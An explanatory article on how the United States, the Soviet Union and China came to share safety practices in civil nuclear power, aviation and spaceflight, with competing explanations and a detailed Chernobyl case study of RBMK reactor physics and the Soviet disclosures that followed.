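# Technical safety norms shared by Cold War rivals in nuclear power, aviation and space

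## Which safety practices the rivals shared, and when

From about 1970, the United States, the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) and China came to follow many of the same safety practices in civil nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight, while continuing to arm against one another. American and Soviet engineers built a docking system together, Soviet airliners came under the rules of a United Nations agency, and Soviet and American reactor operators joined an association whose members inspect one another's plants.

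This sharing is surprising because all three technologies are dual use, meaning that they have both civil and military uses. A reactor can make plutonium for bombs, and a rocket that carries a crew uses much of the same technology as a missile. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence have recently taken a renewed interest in these episodes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the International Space Station as an example of rivals pooling expertise that neither had alone.

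### Norms, standards, certificates, audits and peer reviews

The Carnegie Endowment (2017) complained that people in policy discussions often use the word "norm" for other kinds of instruments. The example of a restaurant kitchen is enough to show the difference.

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should design, operate or report on a hazardous technology, whether or not the law backs it. For example, a cook carrying a hot pan past a colleague calls out "behind". No statute requires this, but a cook who keeps quiet gets shouted at. The usual academic definition, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, is "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". The phrase "actors with a given identity" means that a norm applies to a particular group, such as cooks but not diners, or the people who run reactors.

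A technical standard is a written specification, such as the temperature to which chicken should be cooked. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1976) distinguished standards, which interested parties draw up by consensus or general approval, from regulations, which are binding because a body with legal power issues them. In its *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity, and to which states "will conform". A Recommended Practice is only "desirable". A government that departs from a Standard must notify ICAO. Although ICAO cannot impose fines, its Standards are therefore much closer to regulations than their name suggests.

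A certificate is an authority's statement that a particular person or thing meets a standard. In aviation, the important one is the type certificate, an authority's formal approval that an aircraft design meets its airworthiness rules. An aircraft is airworthy if it meets its approved design and is safe to fly. Other countries' authorities accept a certificate only if they trust the authority that issued it, so a genuine Soviet certificate could be of little help in selling an aircraft abroad.

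An audit checks an organisation against written requirements. ICAO launched its audits in January 1999 and made them mandatory for its members. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they cover the laws, staff and other resources with which governments oversee aviation, but not airlines or airports.

Peer review is a different kind of visit, made by practitioners from other nuclear operators and organised mainly by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes the method as bottom-up. The team watches work at the plant, debates what each observation means, and only then groups the observations into findings. Reviewers rely largely on their own experience to judge what they see. They treat the station manager as the customer and keep the report confidential.

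Peer reviews are kept confidential so that the reviewers can be franker. Wahlström and colleagues observe that when a review is official and its results are likely to come out, the report tends to be diplomatic, and that regulators' reviews become formal because a regulator can intervene. They also see a weakness in relying on reviewers' unwritten knowledge, because without an explicit model of good performance it is hard to say what should count as a finding. Confidentiality also means that people outside the industry have to trust that the reviews are frank.

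### Three levels of convergence

Convergence is the movement of rival states towards the same safety practice. States can converge in their written rules, in what their pilots, engineers and inspectors do, or in results such as accident records. Claims about Cold War cooperation are often based only on shared written rules, on the assumption that conduct and results converged too.

Governments that have accepted the same aviation rules differ widely in their ability to apply them. ICAO's 193 member states share one rulebook, but ICAO reported in July 2026 that the worldwide average score in its audits was 69 per cent, which was an improvement. The score measures a government's capacity for oversight, not the share of rules that airlines obey. The weakest areas were fixing safety problems that an authority had already identified, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out inspections.

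Conduct that matches a rule is better evidence, but it may have little to do with the rule. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala makes this argument about treaties in general. He distinguishes compliance (behaviour conforms to the rule) from implementation (a government passes laws and builds institutions to carry it out) and effectiveness (the rule changes behaviour in the way its makers wanted). His best example is whaling. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so nearly perfect compliance was almost no evidence that the treaties had changed behaviour.

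Evidence later emerged that Soviet whalers may have substantially exceeded the quotas, and that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data to appear compliant. Raustiala adds that the economic collapse of the former Soviet states in the 1990s brought them into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties, because factories that closed stopped polluting. So when a Soviet or Russian practice matches a Western one on paper, at least three other explanations need to be ruled out before crediting the agreement: the practice may be older than the rule, the reports may be false, or the activity may have shrunk.

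Organisations can also follow safety practices without achieving the intended results. In organisational sociology, Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes a gap between policy and practice as one form of "decoupling". Bromley and Powell argue that a less noticed form, between means and ends, has become more common and more consequential. In this form, an organisation does everything it promised to do, but its actions have no clear connection with the goal. A reactor operator could file every report and hold every drill that a safety programme requires without making the plant any safer.

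Safety results are also hard to interpret when accidents are rare. According to ICAO's figures for scheduled commercial flights, accidents fell from 95 in 2024 to 85 in 2025 and fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. Whether 2025 was a better year than 2024 therefore depends on the measure. For one country with a few hundred aircraft or a dozen reactors, a single year's record is very little evidence of safety, and only data covering many years is much use.

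The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, keeps a registry of carriers that have been through its safety audit. IATA (2026) reported 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines on the registry and 2.55 for the rest. The audit may make airlines safer, but it is at least as likely that well-run airlines in well-regulated countries are the ones that sign up. The two figures alone are not enough to determine how much each effect contributes.

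### Three channels

Agreement between the rivals passed through three channels: direct engineering work between two countries, intergovernmental bodies, and industry associations.

In direct bilateral work, engineers from both sides design or test something together. Bucknall and colleagues would class this as collaboration, in which parties pursue a shared goal jointly, rather than coordination, in which they agree on common aims and then pursue them separately. Working together lets engineers share tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can fully write down. It also lets each side see more of the other's technology than a common text would, so it is the most delicate channel for two military rivals.

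ICAO is the UN agency that sets minimum standards for international civil aviation under the Chicago Convention of 1944. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, issues nuclear safety standards and checks that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, it has offered expert safety reviews of individual plants since 1982, but only carries them out when the government concerned asks.

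Governments negotiate treaties, principles and guidelines for space in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The committee has no inspectors and works by consensus, so a single member can hold up a text.

WANO is the most important of the industry associations. Its members, the companies and state bodies that run nuclear power plants, review one another and exchange reports of accidents and near misses. It followed the model of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US industry had created in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to an IAEA description, WANO "has no direct association with governments". That is true of its constitution, but the Soviet operator was part of the state and the large Chinese operators are state-owned, so industry and government were never as separate in the Soviet Union or China as in the United States.

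### The cases in order

| Date | Case | What the rivals came to share | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 onwards | Soviet and Russian airliners | ICAO membership in 1970; Western type certificates for some Russian designs in the 1990s | ICAO, then bilateral work |
| 1972–75 | Apollo–Soyuz | A compatible docking system and a joint flight | Bilateral work |
| 1974 onwards | China's airlines | Active membership of ICAO from 1974; foreign aircraft, training and rules, above all from the 1990s | ICAO, bilateral work, suppliers |
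| 1983–84 | Korean Air Lines 007 | An explicit treaty ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight | ICAO |
| 1986 | Chernobyl | Conventions on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance | IAEA |
| 1989 | WANO | Exchange of operating experience, then peer review | Industry association |
| 1991–94 | China's first nuclear plants | International safety standards and outside reviews | Suppliers, IAEA, WANO |
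| 1992 and 2007 | Reactors and debris in orbit | UN principles on nuclear power sources; UN guidelines on debris | UN space committee |
| 1994 onwards | Shuttle–Mir and the International Space Station | Joint crews, joint hardware and agreed safety requirements | Bilateral work, then a multinational partnership |

The table omits nuclear warheads and biological laboratories because the rivals shared very little in those areas. However, Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised detonation. The transfer was one-way and came before everything in the table.

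A rule's formal dates can fall decades before or after its use in practice. Fifteen of the nineteen annexes that hold ICAO's standards were in place before the Soviet Union joined, so it accepted a rulebook that others had largely written. Formal steps could also come late. According to ICAO's chronology, an official Russian text of the Chicago Convention opened for signature in 1977 but came into force only in September 1999, almost eight years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

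The cases fall into groups by political period. Soviet entry into ICAO, Apollo–Soyuz and China's entry into ICAO all began during détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. The only case from the tense early 1980s is the ban on weapons against civil aircraft, which the ICAO assembly approved unanimously in 1984. Chernobyl and the founding of WANO both came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991. The other cases, and the Western certificates for Russian airliners, came as the Soviet Union was breaking up or afterwards.

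Much of what people call Cold War safety cooperation therefore dates from the Cold War's last five years or the decade after it, especially the practices that let outsiders review a country's safety. WANO began its peer reviews in 1991. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges states to report on their plants for review by other governments, came into force in 1996, and ICAO's mandatory audits followed in 1999. Earlier in the Cold War, the rivals mostly just agreed on written rules, though Apollo–Soyuz was an exception.

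Some of the arrangements have continued even though the rivalry has returned. In May 2026, WANO's *Governance and Structure* still listed a regional centre in Moscow. The association's governors at the time included the heads of the American institute and of Russia's reactor operator, along with two Chinese executives, one representing the Moscow centre and the other the Tokyo centre.

China came to share Western safety practices differently from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was a technical peer of the United States, with its own airliners, reactors and spacecraft built to its own design rules. To converge, it had to change those designs or persuade foreigners that they were equally safe. China came late and bought much of what it used. Western airliners arrived with maintenance schedules and training courses, and the Daya Bay nuclear plant, which opened near Hong Kong in 1994, had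 French reactors. Such a buyer takes on much of the seller's safety practice along with the machine, through a sales contract that doesn't fit well into any of the three channels.

The contrast has limits. China's other early nuclear plant, Qinshan, was largely a Chinese design, and China now builds its own airliners, reactors and space station. When China took up its place in ICAO in 1974, it was also drawing closer to the United States against the Soviet Union, so its first steps towards common aviation rules are weak evidence about what enemies will agree to.

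## Four explanations of why rivals agreed on safety

Most of the cases, such as China's entry into ICAO, have more than one plausible cause. The proposed explanations fall into four types. Rivals may have cooperated because an accident in one country hurts the others (shared exposure), because one side controlled something the other wanted (leverage), because their engineers already knew and trusted one another (working ties), or because their leaders allowed it for reasons of their own (political permission). More than one explanation can be true of the same case, but they lead to different expectations, so the historical record can support or weaken each one.

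### Shared exposure

One explanation is that rivals helped each other to be safe out of self-interest. Fallout crosses borders, and debris from one country's satellite can destroy another's. A reactor accident anywhere can also turn voters against reactors everywhere, so operators with good safety records suffer for the mistakes of the worst. An industry association is a reputation collective if it helps its weakest members in order to protect the reputation of them all.

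RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says Washington may want to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety", as it did when it told Moscow about locks for nuclear warheads. Bucknall and colleagues argue more generally that rivals cooperate on risks none of them can manage alone, and that a country that leads in a technology may give some of it away when that serves its own interests.

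Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident at a Soviet reactor would cost American operators $10 billion in shutdowns, new rules and lost orders. Advice that cuts the yearly chance of that accident by one in a thousand is then worth $10 million a year to them, enough to pay for many visiting engineers. The American side has to subtract from that sum the harm from whatever the advice adds to Soviet military strength. Helpers should therefore share accident reports and operating procedures freely but be sparing with designs. RAND similarly suggests that, for AI, risk-management protocols or incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical work.

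The explanation does not easily account for when rivals acted. The exposure exists from the day the first reactor starts up, so something else, presumably an accident, has to make people act. There is also a free-rider problem, because every operator gains when any one of them pays for the help. Companies also sometimes benefit from a competitor's accident. An American manufacturer might gain a customer if a Soviet airliner crashed, so the motive to help should be weaker among aircraft makers than among reactor operators.

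A serious accident that frightened the rivals but led to no cooperation would count heavily against the shared-exposure explanation. So would a case where rivals stopped helping each other during a political quarrel even though the danger had not changed.

### Leverage

A state may adopt foreign safety standards because it has to. An airliner cannot be sold abroad if foreign authorities refuse to certify it. Reactor suppliers, aid donors and governments that grant landing rights can also make safety standards a condition. Bucknall and colleagues mention a milder form of this pressure, in which companies cooperate with firms in a rival country to keep their products compatible and avoid losing a market.

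US law attaches conditions to nuclear exports by requiring a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before any major sale. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, which sets out the State Department's position, explains that each agreement legally binds the partner to standards on peaceful use, international safeguards and the physical protection of material. These conditions concern bombs and theft rather than reactor accidents, so they show that a seller can export its rules along with its equipment, but not whether sellers did so for safety. Pan, in *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, describes a "prevailing narrative" in which the United States must win the race for nuclear markets partly to uphold global safety norms, but gives more credit to steady scientific and technical diplomacy.

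Money can lead rivals to agree on safety, as a market can. In the early 1990s the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* argued for an intensive programme that would let Washington guide the fate of Russia's military-scientific complex. It called for strict checks on how Russia spent the funds and minimal transfer of militarily sensitive technology.

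A state's desire to learn from a rival can be mistaken for a response to pressure. Hecker (2026), a participant in the cooperation, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety and was "eager to learn". A buyer who already wants the seller's safety practices does not have to be threatened into adopting them. If leverage was the cause, there should be signs of it, such as a manufacturer that brings only its export models up to the foreign standard, or an operator that does the minimum the inspector will accept. The best evidence against leverage would be a state that adopted a costly standard when it had nothing to sell, buy or borrow, or that kept to the standard after the market had closed.

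### Working ties

Engineers in rival countries had learned the same physics and worried about many of the same failures. The standard theory of how such people influence governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. His *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject (Haas 1992) defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests for whether a claim is sound, and a common policy project.

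According to the theory, leaders turn to specialists when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis has disrupted their habits. The specialists' explanations of cause and effect shape the leaders' view of the national interest. If specialists in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments can adopt matching policies. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they make their views part of routine work. Haas argues that cooperation may therefore persist after the distribution of power no longer compels it.

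In Haas's account, an epistemic community differs from a lobby in that its members would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against them. In the whaling negotiations, for example, the whale biologists were an epistemic community, but the whaling industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

The best-known Cold War applications concern arms control. Emanuel Adler's study in the same issue, *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), credits an American community of experts with creating the shared understanding on which nuclear arms control rested. No nuclear war had taken place, so leaders relied on the experts' abstract models instead of experience. Some of the persuasion happened at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met from the late 1950s. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reports that Soviet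 participants did not at first accept that missile defences could be dangerous, and that their American counterparts worked hard to convince them that each side was safer if the other could still retaliate.

Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, drew on Russian archives and interviews to argue that such networks were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found the case strong and thought the networks could claim part of the credit for the halt to nuclear testing that Gorbachev declared in 1985.

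Arms control is an awkward model for engineering safety, however, because Pugwash scientists had to persuade governments to adopt a doctrine, while two teams designing a docking mechanism mostly have to make it work. Haas also distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession, whose members may share methods without sharing a political purpose, and many reactor and spacecraft engineers belong only to the profession. The working-ties explanation of safety cooperation is therefore looser than Haas's theory. It requires engineers who have met often enough to trust one another's work, and it emphasizes tacit knowledge, which Haas hardly discusses. Haas's theory has also not developed much. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, and only single cases.

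Still, people who have run such programmes stress the importance of existing relationships. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six years of joint work between Stanford University and Chinese agencies, starting in 2014, that built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists. RAND also thinks past contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

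Haas acknowledges limits to this explanation. One contributor to the journal issue, John Ikenberry, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Earlier scholars had found that contacts between officials of different countries waned once an issue became important enough for leaders to take over. Expertise can even end cooperation. Talks on international commodity agreements collapsed after new knowledge showed that there were no joint gains.

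To show that experts mattered, Haas asks researchers to identify the experts, establish what they believed, trace what they did, and find the credible alternatives that their influence ruled out. Showing that engineers from both sides were friends does not meet that standard. Working relationships would explain little if teams of strangers cooperated just as well, or if well-connected engineers made no progress for years until a leader gave the order.

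### Political permission

The last explanation attributes cooperation mainly to political leaders. Sagdeev and Eisenhower (2016), in *United States-Soviet Space Cooperation*, describe joint work that grew when relations warmed and shrank when they soured. Roald Sagdeev had directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, so the leaders' decisions affected his own work. *Soviet Space Cooperation* also attributes Apollo–Soyuz to détente.

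Soviet experts could do very little without approval. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) cites papers from January 1960 in which the president of the Academy of Sciences proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that it send a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva. The matter went to the committee's Secretariat the following month. Western governments also interfered. Evangelista and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the US State Department barred some of the government's arms-control advisers from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

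In another version, Soviet weakness was decisive. Abrams describes but rejects the popular belief that Ronald Reagan's military spending pushed the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and forced Gorbachev to change course. Applied to safety, the argument would be that Moscow let foreigners look inside its plants once it was too weak to keep them out. This is close to the leverage explanation, except that nobody need have attached a condition, since a government in trouble may simply have become less able to refuse.

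Several writers dispute the importance of good relations. *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) argues that cooperation was significant even in the years before the Moon landing, and the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) counts space among the few collaborations that survived the Cold War's tensions. Clayton Swope, in CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, denies that détente produced the joint flight, because officials and scientists had been laying its foundations since the late 1950s. The timing weakens this objection. The flight came only during a thaw, after nearly two decades of groundwork, so political permission may well have been what was missing.

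The influence of experts is hard to separate from that of leaders. Evangelista found that after 1989 transnational networks had more freedom to promote their policies in Moscow but less success in getting them carried out. A likely reason is that they had previously needed to convince only a few people at the top of a centralised state. The two explanations may also apply to different stages of the same programme. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American–Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s, notes that people usually blame high politics for the programmes' failure, and looks for their origins in networks of scientists and strategists.

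The political permission explanation holds that government consent was the main limit on cooperation, so cooperation rose and fell with relations between the capitals and owed little to accidents, markets or friendships. Cooperation that began in a tense period, or continued through a rupture, would count against this explanation. The weaker claim that official projects cannot go ahead if the government forbids them is always true, so it explains little.

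### Where the four part

| | When cooperation starts | Who begins it | What they withhold | If relations collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure | After an accident or a near miss | Those with most to lose from someone else's accident | Designs of military or commercial value, but not accident reports | It continues, because the danger remains |
| Leverage | When a state needs a market, a supplier, a route or money | The side that wants the deal, on the other side's terms | The stronger side keeps its technology; the weaker has to open its files | It lasts as long as the trade or aid does |
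| Working ties | After years of contact, once leaders need advice | Engineers and scientists | Little within the joint task, almost everything outside it | It survives in institutions and friendships, then fades as people retire |
| Political permission | During a thaw, or when one side is weak | Heads of government and foreign ministries | Whatever leaders forbid, and more as relations worsen | It stops soon afterwards |

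Some evidence fits more than one explanation. NTI (2026), a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official contact between the United States and China on nuclear security. Yet experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. The meeting could support the explanation based on working ties, while the breakdown in official contact could support the one based on political permission.

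The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- **Is a disaster enough?** If shared exposure is the main cause, a bad enough accident should bring rivals together by itself. The other explanations require something more, such as a buyer, a network of experts or a willing leader.
- **Does cooperation need enforcement?** Those who stress leverage expect standards without penalties to stay on paper. Those who stress exposure or working ties think that fear of common disgrace, or the opinion of fellow engineers, can be enough.
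- **Does market access do the work?** A state that wants to sell aircraft may adopt foreign rules for the sake of the sale, or its engineers may have come to think the rules are right.
- **Can rivals protect their military secrets?** Making a joint system safe may require each side to understand how the other's equipment fails, and the same knowledge can be useful in a war.
- **Does cooperation outlast a political break?** A danger that both sides still face, a contract still in force and a long friendship are each a reason to carry on. Leaders can overrule all three, and the dispute is over how often they do.

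## Chernobyl: whether a shared disaster is enough

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the unit 4 reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine ran out of control during a test and exploded. The fallout reached Sweden within two days. If a shared danger alone can bring rivals together, it should have done so after Chernobyl, and to some extent it did. Within five months governments had drawn up two treaties, and the Soviet Union had begun to modify its other reactors of the same type. But a franker account of the causes took six years, and no reactor closed under Western pressure until the Soviet Union had dissolved.

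The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design of the 1960s in which some 1,600 tubes of fuel and boiling water pass through a huge stack of graphite. According to *The Accident and the Safety of RBMK-Reactors* (1996), a study by GRS, Germany's reactor safety institute, the designers wanted to build many large reactors quickly from proven parts. American commercial plants used other kinds of reactor, so their operators had more reason to worry about the public's reaction to the RBMK's particular faults than to study the faults themselves.

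### Why steam speeds up an RBMK

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. In most Western reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, so if it boils away the reaction weakens. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the slowing, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb neutrons. When the water turns to steam, the graphite still slows neutrons but much of the absorption stops. The power rises, which boils more water. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and say that a reactor that behaves like this has a positive void coefficient.

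The danger depends on a quantity called reactivity. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, the reactivity is ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is zero when the power is steady. More than 99 per cent of neutrons are "prompt", meaning they appear at the instant of fission. The rest, a fraction called β (beta) of 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, come later, from the decay of fission products. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable, because the reaction can grow only slowly while its growth depends on them. Once ρ exceeds β, the prompt neutrons alone are enough to make the reaction grow. The reactor is then "prompt-critical", and no control rod can move fast enough to stop it.

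IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) puts the effect of losing all the water, in an RBMK with a normal mix of old and new fuel, at +4β to +5β, where β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed. At the middle figure, 4.5β, and with β taken as 0.5 per cent, the reactivity ρ is 0.0225 and the multiplication factor *k* is 1/(1 − 0.0225), or about 1.023. Even without the delayed neutrons, each generation is 1.023 × 0.995 ≈ 1.018 times the last. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, an illustrative round figure, the power doubles about every 40 milliseconds. If the effect is proportional to the steam, losing less than a quarter of the water takes a steady reactor past the threshold at which the chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons.

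After the modifications, Russian measurements at the two surviving Chernobyl units gave about +0.7β. At that value, ρ is 0.0035 and *k* is about 1.0035, so the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 1.0035 × 0.995 ≈ 0.9985 and die away. The power still rises, but only as fast as the late neutrons allow, which gives a shutdown system seconds to act.

That comparison makes the modified reactor look slightly better than it was, because the Russians took their measurements near full power. GRS calculated that the effect could reach 1.6β at the lowest power and with the fewest inserted rods that the new rules allowed, and that it would still exceed 2β in the condition of unit 4 just before the accident. GRS still thought a repeat of the accident was hardly possible, because there was a new fast shutdown system and hot fuel tends to damp the reaction.

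The designers knew that the void effect would turn positive as the fuel aged, but they badly underestimated it. A fresh RBMK core contains about 200 fixed absorbers and has a slightly negative void effect, but operators removed the absorbers as the fuel aged, to get more energy from it. Measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, began in 1973 and showed the effect climbing to about +5β. The designers had calculated that it would peak at +2β and then turn negative, so that a reactor that lost its water would shut itself down.

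### Control rods that briefly added reactivity

Most of an RBMK's control rods enter the core from above. Each had a neutron absorber and, hanging below it, a 4.5-metre graphite displacer that kept water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. With the rod fully out, the displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so an emergency shutdown at first made the bottom of the core more reactive. At 0.4 metres a second, the displacer took about three seconds to pass through the water, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

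This mattered only when nearly all the rods were out at once. Soviet engineers used the operating reactivity margin to express how much of the rods remained in the core, as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. Calculations made after the accident showed that a shutdown with a margin of 30 rods cut reactivity strongly, while one with 15, the permitted minimum, removed less than 1β in the first six seconds. With a margin of seven rods, the calculations showed that a shutdown added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

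Unit 4 had a margin of about seven. The crew were testing whether a turbine coasting to a stop could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, and they could raise it to only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. They withdrew rods to compensate for a buildup of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. That strengthened the void effect and left the shutdown system at its worst. As the turbine slowed, so did four of the eight main pumps, and more of the water turned to steam before somebody pressed the emergency button.

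Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA considers the rods to have probably been a decisive factor, but three Soviet computer models gave peak powers ranging from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the runaway recorded three seconds after the button was pressed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the usual account of boiling at the bottom of the core was wrong too. The rods needed fixing whatever caused the surge, because the fault could have destroyed a reactor.

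### The repairs

World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* lists much the same modifications as the IAEA and GRS:

| | April 1986 | After modification |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Extra fixed absorbers in a mature core | Few or none | 80–90 in most reactors |
| Normal margin of inserted rods | 26–30 | 43–48 |
| Minimum margin | 15 | 30 |
| Time to insert the control rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
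| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, removing over 2β in under 2.5 seconds |
| Water below a withdrawn rod's graphite | 1.25 metres | None |
| Effect of losing all the water | +4β to +5β | +0.1β to +1.0β near full power, 1994–95 |

The extra absorbers reduce the water's share of absorption, so losing the water matters less. They also waste neutrons, which the richer fuel makes up for. Richer fuel lowers the void effect further because it leaves the neutrons faster on average, according to the European Nuclear Society. The IAEA warned that this further reduction would disappear if operators used the richer fuel to run each load for longer.

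Soviet engineers already knew most of this without foreign help. The Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading reactor laboratory, called for a faster shutdown system in 1976. In 1983 physicists found the rod fault while starting up new RBMKs at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's unit 4. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised restrictions on withdrawing rods, but these never came. Yet less than six weeks after the explosion the authorities had a list of the main technical measures, and by 1991 every operating RBMK had the fast shutdown system.

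On this evidence, the disaster was enough to make the Soviet Union change its reactors, which it did with its own money and mostly its own ideas. It is less clear whether the disaster made the Soviet Union converge with the West, because Soviet safety rules were already demanding on paper. Regulations from 1973 and 1974 required designers either to avoid a positive power coefficient, meaning that reactivity rises overall as power rises, or to prove the reactor safe with one. A Soviet commission later found that the RBMK broke that rule and several others. Only after April 1986 were the rules applied to the RBMK.

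### What the Soviet delegation told Vienna

The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, visited Moscow in May 1986, and the IAEA dates the Soviet offer of information to 9 May. Mikhail Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident five days later, in a television address 18 days after it happened. From 25 to 29 August, leading Soviet scientists presented the first published account of the accident to foreign experts in Vienna.

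The Soviet experts described the runaway and the positive void effect, and handed over data on the power level and control rod positions. But they blamed the explosion on an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators, and did not mention that the shutdown rods could add reactivity. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, found the explanation plausible and did not look for another. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1, was an agreed text that the Soviet experts helped to prepare.

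The concealment did not last, because the Soviet team had disclosed enough for others to work out the rest. Analysts who used the Vienna data found that the void effect alone could not easily produce such a sharp rise in power. Some of them, apparently Westerners first, proposed that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts admitted the fault in the rods at another Vienna conference in 1987.

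INSAG revised its judgement in its 1992 report, INSAG-7. By then it had the findings of a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator had appointed in 1990 under Nikolai Shteynberg. Several of the operators' supposed violations turned out not to be violations. No rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts, although Soviet experts had told INSAG that one did. The chief engineer had authority to disconnect the emergency cooling, and the procedures required the crew to block one of the automatic shutdown signals at low power. The crew did let the rod margin fall below its limit, but nobody had told them that it affected the void coefficient, and the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

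INSAG-7 therefore put more weight on the design and on poor "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. INSAG had coined that term in 1986 for the attitudes and management practices that make safety a priority. The report still strongly criticized the crew for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the planned condition.

The 1992 report also drew attention to an accident at the Leningrad plant on 30 November 1975, in an RBMK that was running with a margin well below 15 rods. A fuel channel burst and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but the commission that followed recommended urgent work on how the reactor behaved when its water turned to steam. The staff at Chernobyl never learned the real causes. The ministry that designed the RBMK also ran the nuclear weapons programme, and until 1984 it included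 the body that supervised nuclear safety. Soviet secrecy therefore kept the information not only from foreigners but also from Soviet operators, to whom it would have been more useful in 1975.

### Agreements without penalties

On 26 September 1986, only five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. The first requires a government to tell other states promptly about an accident whose fallout could cross a border and endanger them. It covers both military and civil reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The second sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident and lets other countries decide what they can offer.

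These were real commitments, and the Soviet silence of late April had shown why they were needed, but neither obliged anyone to alter a reactor or admit an inspector. A UK government file from the time records that the IAEA wanted to add $2 million to a budget of $6 million and create about 15 professional posts. This was a modest response to the worst accident in the history of nuclear power.

Plant operators formed their own association, WANO, which attributes its founding to the accident (WANO, 2026). The US and Soviet governments also began to work together directly. On the second anniversary of the explosion, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Soviet counterparts signed a memorandum on civilian reactor safety, and joint working groups took up subjects such as fire protection and the embrittlement of reactor vessels by radiation. The two countries' existing agreement on atomic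 energy, from 1973, had dealt mainly with fusion, fast reactors and basic physics.

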